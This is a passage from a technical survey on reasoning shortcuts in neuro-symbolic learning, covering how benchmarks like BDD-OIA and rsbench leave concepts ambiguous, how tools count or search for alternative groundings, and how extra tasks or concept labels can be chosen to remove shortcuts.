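He and Li also analyzed BDD-OIA, which already has a fairly rich knowledge base. A green light, a moving vehicle ahead to follow or a clear road means the car can go forward. A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means it must stop. Other rules cover left and right turns and rule out stopping and going forward at the same time. Marconato and colleagues also describe a rule that makes "road clear" the opposite of "obstacle". Even with these rules, He and Li report 74,240 solutions for the 21 concepts, with a disagreement of 15.

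The solutions therefore agree on only six concepts. By He and Li's bound, the average concept error could be as high as 15/21, or 71%. Fifteen concepts with two options each would allow at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 solutions, fewer than they counted, so a solution must choose among more than two options per concept, for example among the 21 names.

Much of the ambiguity comes from the form of the rules. The stopping rule joins "red light" and "stop sign" with "or", so a network can swap the two concepts without changing the decision to stop. The rule that a road with an obstacle isn't clear doesn't help, because it involves neither concept. A rule that a light is never red and green at once would expose the swap only in scenes with both a stop sign and a green light, and few junctions have both. More rules about turning or following other cars would separate the two concepts only if they treated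 red lights and stop signs differently.

He and Li trained four methods with these rules, each with five random seeds.

| Method | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 27.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| Abductive learning, one explanation per example | 75.2% | 66.9% |
| Abductive learning, several weighted explanations | 60.9% | 88.4% |

The method with the best labels did not have the best concepts, as expected if the rules don't fully determine the concepts and the training method influences which ones the model learns. The sizes of the differences are less reliable because He and Li ran the first two methods with the rsbench code and the other two with their own implementations, and the two sets of code may score concepts differently. If DeepProbLog's score were an average over individual true-or-false concepts, exactly 0% would mean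 that it got every concept wrong in every scene, whereas random guessing would get about half right.

The remaining option is to label the concepts directly, but this has limits on real driving images. Marconato and colleagues trained an extractor on the concept annotations of BDD-OIA alone, then applied the rules, and reached an F1 score of 60.3 on the concepts and 64.8 on the actions. Some of the annotations are also wrong. In many scenes where the car can turn left, the concepts that would justify the turn are marked as absent. When the group trained DeepProbLog with both action labels and these annotations, it learned to predict those concepts as absent too, which is the same effect a wrong rule would have.

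## What it costs to check a set of tasks and design more

Before paying for another task's labels, a designer can check whether the task would remove the remaining shortcuts. The surviving groundings depend only on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data and what the extractor can express, so a program can compute them without images or training.

### Counting with a logic formula

The benchmark suite rsbench, presented in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), includes such a program, called countrss. It encodes the question as one logical formula over true-or-false variables. The eight tasks in the greedy-repair experiment also came from rsbench.

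1. One set of variables records how the network reads each value, for example whether it reads a true 0 in the first position as a 1 in the second. Three binary concepts have six values in all, so this takes 6 × 6 = 36 variables.
2. A smaller set records which true concept each output depends on. This matters in scenes with several objects, where a network might report the color of one object as the color of another.
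3. The formula requires that every true value has a single reading within an output.
4. For every combination of concepts in the training data, it requires that the rules, applied to the network's reading, give the correct label. If there are several tasks, the label is the list of all their labels.

Each solution of the formula is one surviving grounding, and a program called a model counter counts them. An exact counter rewrites the formula as a diagram from which it can read off the number. An approximate counter adds random conditions that each keep about half of the solutions until few enough remain to list, then doubles that count once for each condition to estimate the total. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, countrss works on every rsbench task except BDD-OIA.

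They tried it on two rules over three bits, with complete training data and with a single example.

| Training data | "And" | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

All of these numbers can be reproduced by assuming that each output bit depends on a different input bit. There are six ways to match outputs to inputs. Each output can copy its input, flip it, always be 0, or always be 1, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 groundings before training. One exclusive-or example rules out half of them. With complete data, "and" requires all three outputs to copy their inputs, which leaves 6 groundings. Exclusive-or also allows any two outputs to flip, which leaves 6 × 4 = 24. The paper calls these numbers counts of shortcuts, but they include the intended grounding, so the complete data leave 5 and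 23 shortcuts.

Removing the restriction on what each output can depend on increases the number of solutions for three-bit exclusive-or from 24 to 65,536. A count is therefore meaningful only for a particular architecture, which users can describe in countrss by adding constraints.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that such counts can predict what networks learn. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the exclusive-or of four bits, with a separate network for each position. The label stays correct if an even number of the four networks flip their bit, so eight groundings give correct labels. One has every bit right, one has every bit wrong, and the other six have two bits right. Over five runs, label accuracy was 0.99 and concept accuracy was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.06. They interpret this as the models preferring neither the intended reading nor the shortcut.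 But if the runs had split between all right and all wrong, the standard deviation would be around 0.5. The small spread suggests that the networks learned groundings with two bits flipped, which are also the most common kind.

### Searching for one alternative

You can check whether any shortcut remains by searching for a single one, without counting them all. Takemura and colleagues do this with answer-set programming, in which the user describes what a valid solution must look like and a solver finds the solutions. Their program for the four-symbol example has only a few rules. Each symbol has exactly one name, and optionally each name belongs to exactly one symbol. The names of n₀ and n₃ must sum to 3, as must those of n₁ and n₂. The last rule excludes the intended naming. If the solver then finds no solution, no shortcut exists.

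Before searching, the procedure checks that the intended naming satisfies the constraints, which can catch some mistakes in the rules. In the earlier example, an engineer wrote the rule for "both symbols are 0", but the labels followed "and". A pair of 1s with the label 1 would fail this check, whereas training on that rule would reach a perfect loss with every concept wrong.

Takemura and colleagues justify their approach partly by how much rsbench's approximate method has to enumerate. They say it lists every possible combination of concepts, which they put at 3,125 for MNIST-Half and about 387 million for Kandinsky. The two numbers count different things. Kandinsky scenes have 18 attributes with three possible values each, so 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, is the number of possible scenes. But 3,125 is 5⁵, the number of ways to give each of five digits one of five labels. The comparable number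 for MNIST-Half is 25, the number of possible digit pairs.

The formula that Bortolotti and colleagues published also needs only the concept combinations in the training data. SDD-OIA has 6,820 training images, so its formula covers at most 6,820 of the roughly two million combinations of 21 binary concepts. The formula can still be large, because each combination adds another copy of the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues list scaling to larger tasks as future work.

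Takemura and colleagues keep their programs small by using very few constraints, such as the eight handwritten scenes for each driving task. Leaving out constraints can add solutions but never remove any. So if the eight scenes leave only the intended grounding, a full dataset that contains them does too. If they leave others as well, the full dataset may still rule those out.

### What the search found on eight tasks

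The table repeats the shortcut counts from the repair experiment and adds the number of possible one-to-one namings and the average time the one-to-one search took. The solver stopped after 10,000 solutions.

| Task | Possible one-to-one namings | Shortcuts, names may repeat | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| MNIST-Math | 24 | 4 | 0 | 0.30 |
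| MNIST-Half | 120 | 2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 3,628,800 | 35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Kandinsky | 40,320 | capped | 3,455 | 0.38 |
| CLE4EVR | 40,320 | capped | 5,759 | 0.42 |
| BDD-OIA | 5.1 × 10¹⁹ | capped | capped | 0.52 |
| SDD-OIA | 5.1 × 10¹⁹ | capped | capped | 0.52 |

For the driving tasks, the true number is at least 10,000 under either restriction. The one-to-one counts for CLE4EVR and Kandinsky are complete. On CLE4EVR, the constraints leave exactly one in seven possible namings.

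The one-to-one column shows no shortcuts for MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math, but both have shortcuts that merge digits. On MNIST-Half, a network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get the right sums, because 2 + 3 becomes 3 + 2 and 2 + 4 becomes 3 + 3.

The Kandinsky count is hard to interpret because using only two scenes tends to raise it, while dropping ten of the 18 concepts tends to lower it.

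They conclude from the times that checking is practical even with 21 outputs. But the search took as long on a task with two possible namings as on the one with 3.6 million, so most of the 0.3 seconds probably goes to starting the solver. The driving tasks were easy for the solver, since it only had to find 10,000 solutions where solutions are plentiful. The search should be slow on a large task with few or no shortcuts, where the solver must rule out everything else. The largest task in this table on which it did that has ten outputs.

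### How hard checking can get

Takemura and colleagues also prove how hard these problems are when the constraints can be any logical rules and the number of concepts can grow.

- Deciding whether no shortcut remains is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and here the proof is a shortcut. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every case of such a problem.
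- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.
- Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

The proof of the first two results turns any logical formula into a naming problem. In the formula "x₁ or x₂", for example, each variable gets two outputs and two names, "true" and "false", and the two outputs must take different names. Naming the outputs therefore means choosing true or false for each variable. The constraints accept the intended naming, which makes every variable true, and accept any other naming only if it satisfies the formula.

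Making both variables true satisfies "x₁ or x₂", so the intended naming would match one of the formula's solutions, and that solution would not count as a shortcut. The proof avoids this by adding a variable y and the condition that y is false. Of the eight possible namings, the constraints now accept the intended one and three others, which match the three ways to make "x₁ or x₂" true. The shortcuts correspond exactly to the formula's solutions, so a formula with no solution gives no shortcuts. A fast method for checking tasks would therefore also give a fast way to recognize formulas that can't be satisfied.

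Constraints of the form "either this is the intended naming, or the following must hold" don't occur in sums or traffic rules. The theorem shows that no method is fast on every possible set of constraints, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, but many realistic sets are easy to check. For two modular sums, it is enough to compare the least common multiple of the moduli with 10.

There is also a quick test for any task that applies one shared extractor to every symbol. It comes from a 2023 theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, which Marconato and colleagues explain in their survey. The designer computes the label of each input that repeats a single concept, from (0, 0) to (9, 9) for pairs of digits. If all these labels differ and such inputs occur in training, no shortcut exists, because reading a 4 as anything else would give the pair (4, 4) the wrong label. The test takes ten calculations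 for ten digits and also rules out merging shortcuts.

With several tasks, the lists of labels must differ. By my calculation, across all pairs of moduli from 2 to 10, the test confirms 21 of the 26 pairs that determine the digits. It misses the other five, such as 3 and 4, where (0, 0) and (6, 6) have the same labels because 12 is a multiple of both. The solver finds only one solution for moduli 3 and 4, but it needs mixed pairs of digits. Passing the test is therefore enough to accept a set of tasks, but a set that fails may still determine the digits if the data are complete.

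### Choosing the fewest tasks

The result about the smallest repair relies on Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. Takemura and colleagues start with unconstrained outputs and a library of possible constraints, each of which fixes a group of outputs to their correct values. Any output that isn't fixed allows a shortcut, so finding the smallest repair means finding the fewest groups that cover all the outputs. The proof lets outputs share a name because, if each name could be used only once, the last output's name would follow by elimination.

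Choosing extra tasks has the same form. Suppose the designer has a list of the remaining shortcuts. Each candidate task removes the shortcuts that get at least one of its labels wrong. By Proposition 4, several tasks together remove every shortcut that any one of them removes. The designer therefore needs to find the smallest set of tasks that together remove every shortcut on the list.

This shows that a method for Set Cover can choose tasks, but not that choosing tasks is hard, since tasks might produce only easy instances of Set Cover. Takemura and colleagues prove hardness only for pins. Their proof carries over if the library may contain any task, because labeling single symbols with their values is itself a task and has the same effect as a pin. This argument doesn't show whether the choice remains hard when every candidate is, say, a sum over the same images.

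A designer who can accept more tasks than the minimum can use the standard method for Set Cover, which here means repeatedly adding the task that removes the most remaining shortcuts. Suppose six shortcuts remain. Two candidate tasks remove three each and together remove all six, while a third removes four, two from each of those groups of three. The method picks the third task first and then adds both of the others, so it uses three tasks when two would be enough. With k shortcuts, it never uses more than about 1 + ln k times the minimum number of tasks.

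Takemura and colleagues' greedy repair lacks this guarantee because it doesn't compare how many shortcuts each pin would remove. They leave approximate methods for future work. The standard method would also require the number of shortcuts each candidate removes, and finding that number is a counting problem.

### What people have to supply

For tasks of the size studied so far, computing takes little time compared with the work people must do to write correct rules for every task and label the inputs for each one. BDD-OIA has 16,082 training images, so adding one yes-or-no question about every image requires 16,082 more answers.

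The new task doesn't need a label for every image if a few images contain the combinations that expose the shortcuts, but someone has to know which images those are. The solver helps because it returns actual shortcuts. For example, a designer who sees that the network could swap "red light" and "stop sign" knows that the next task must treat them differently.

Both programs require a list of the concept combinations that occur in the data. In rsbench, getting this list takes little work because a generator chose the concepts before drawing the images. For real photographs without concept labels, someone has to look through the images to find the combinations. The designer can instead describe a few scenes that certainly occur and run the check on those alone. If only the intended grounding survives, the rest of the data can't bring a shortcut back. If other groundings survive, the designer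 must describe more scenes or add a task.

A good set of tasks also needs enough informative examples. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on two tasks at once, using images of eight digits and 1,000 training examples. One task was to predict whether the first two digits have the same sum as the next two, and the other whether the fifth and sixth digits have the same product as the last two. Over five runs, label accuracy averaged 0.80 and concept accuracy averaged 0.11, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

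They chose this pair as particularly prone to shortcuts and say that a network could solve it by reading every digit as a 4. That works only for images in which both equations hold. If the data contained every combination, the two tasks would determine the digits:

1. Because 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, the readings of 0, 1 and 2 must be equally spaced. The same argument applies to every three consecutive digits.
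2. The spacing can't be zero, since the network must also recognize unequal sums. The ten readings therefore run from 0 to 9 or from 9 to 0.
3. The product task excludes the reversed order. 0 × 1 equals 0 × 2, but the reversed readings give 9 × 8 and 9 × 7.

So either the networks failed to fit the training labels, or the 1,000 examples left out combinations that the argument depends on. Running countrss on those examples could help tell which. This matters because a third task might help if combinations are missing, but would do little if the networks can't fit two tasks.

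### Asking for the concepts instead

Instead of adding another task, one can ask someone for the concepts. If each answer gives the true value of one symbol, it takes at least log_r(k + 1) questions, rounded up, where k is the number of shortcuts and r is the number of possible values. This is the same minimum as for pins. Takemura and colleagues also give an upper limit, the number of symbols on which the surviving groundings disagree. Asking about all of these is always enough because the groundings agree on the rest. In the four-symbol example, the lower limit is two, the upper limit is four, and two questions are enough.

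The limits can be far apart. The table applies them to a single modular sum with complete data. The paper does not include the column giving the number actually needed.

| Modulus | One-to-one solutions | Lower limit | Questions needed | Ambiguous digits (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28,800 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 864 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 144 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
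| 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

For moduli 2 to 9, each group of digits with the same remainder needs an answer for all but one of its digits. For modulus 10, any single answer excludes the shift by 5. If the network can give two digits the same name, elimination no longer works, and moduli 2 to 9 need exactly as many questions as the upper limit.

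Takemura and colleagues suggest asking next about the symbol that has the most distinct names among the remaining candidates. This never takes more questions than there are shortcuts or ambiguous symbols, whichever is smaller. Their estimate for asking at random is less useful because it gives about 20 questions for the four-symbol example, where there are only four symbols to ask about.

With He and Li's 74,240 solutions and 15 ambiguous concepts, BDD-OIA would take between 4 and 15 questions, if each solution assigns names from the list of 21 concepts. That is far fewer than the 16,082 labels for another task, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Each question reveals the meaning of an output for all images at once, assuming that the network already treats, for example, all stop signs alike. In practice, annotators label individual images, and the network has to generalize from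 them to the others.

The rsbench experiments allow a rough comparison of rules and concept labels. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog had the rule for addition but no concept labels, and it reached an F1 score of 0.94 on the sums and 0.06 on the digits. A concept bottleneck model, which learns to predict the sum from the digits instead of following a given rule, had 100 examples with concept labels, covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. It scored 0.89 on the sums and 0.44 on the digits, about what a model would get by recognizing little more than those four. In theory, the rule for addition and correct labels for one even and one odd digit would determine all ten digits, but neither model had both the rule and concept labels.

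Concept labels are therefore the better choice when an annotator can recognize the concepts and each label, combined with the rules, also gives information about other concepts. Adding a task makes more sense when its labels already exist, for example from a car's record of its driver's actions, or when the concepts are hard to judge from an image.

### Generating tasks automatically

Bortolotti and colleagues recommend counting shortcuts while designing a task, so that the designer can improve it before training. A program could also design tasks by generating candidate rules and keeping those that leave the fewest groundings. For the exclusive-or of two bits, there are few enough candidates to try them all by hand.

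There are 16 yes-or-no rules on two bits. With a shared extractor and complete data, the only shortcut is the swap of 0 and 1, and 12 of the 16 rules remove it, so a rule picked at random has a 75% chance of working. The four exceptions are the two constant rules, exclusive-or itself, and its opposite.

With an extractor that reads both bits together, only four of the 16 rules leave no shortcut. The second label must separate (0, 0) from (1, 1) and (0, 1) from (1, 0), and only the first bit, the second bit and their opposites do both. A search that scored rules only by how many shortcuts remain would therefore end up selecting a rule that amounts to a concept label. On a larger problem it might take several steps to reach such a rule, but it would still favor one, because a rule that reveals a concept excludes every grounding that misreads it.

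A search that minimizes the count can also choose the worse task. After a task with modulus 2, it would choose modulus 5 over modulus 3, although modulus 5 leaves a higher average concept error. Scoring tasks by average error would avoid this, but average error is harder to calculate.

Trying every rule soon becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. Five binary concepts already allow about 4.3 billion yes-or-no rules, so a generator would have to favor short ones, which are also easier for people to check and apply. The 2026 task generator described earlier would still need a separate counting step.

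The labels remain the main difficulty. A program can compute the label for a generated rule only when an image's concepts are known, and if they are known for enough images, the network can train on the concepts directly. For real images, a person or a sensor has to supply the label. A useful generator would therefore start from questions that people or instruments already answer about the data, and use the counting tools to choose among them. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues say that finding effective remedies for shortcuts without a significant annotation cost is an open problem.
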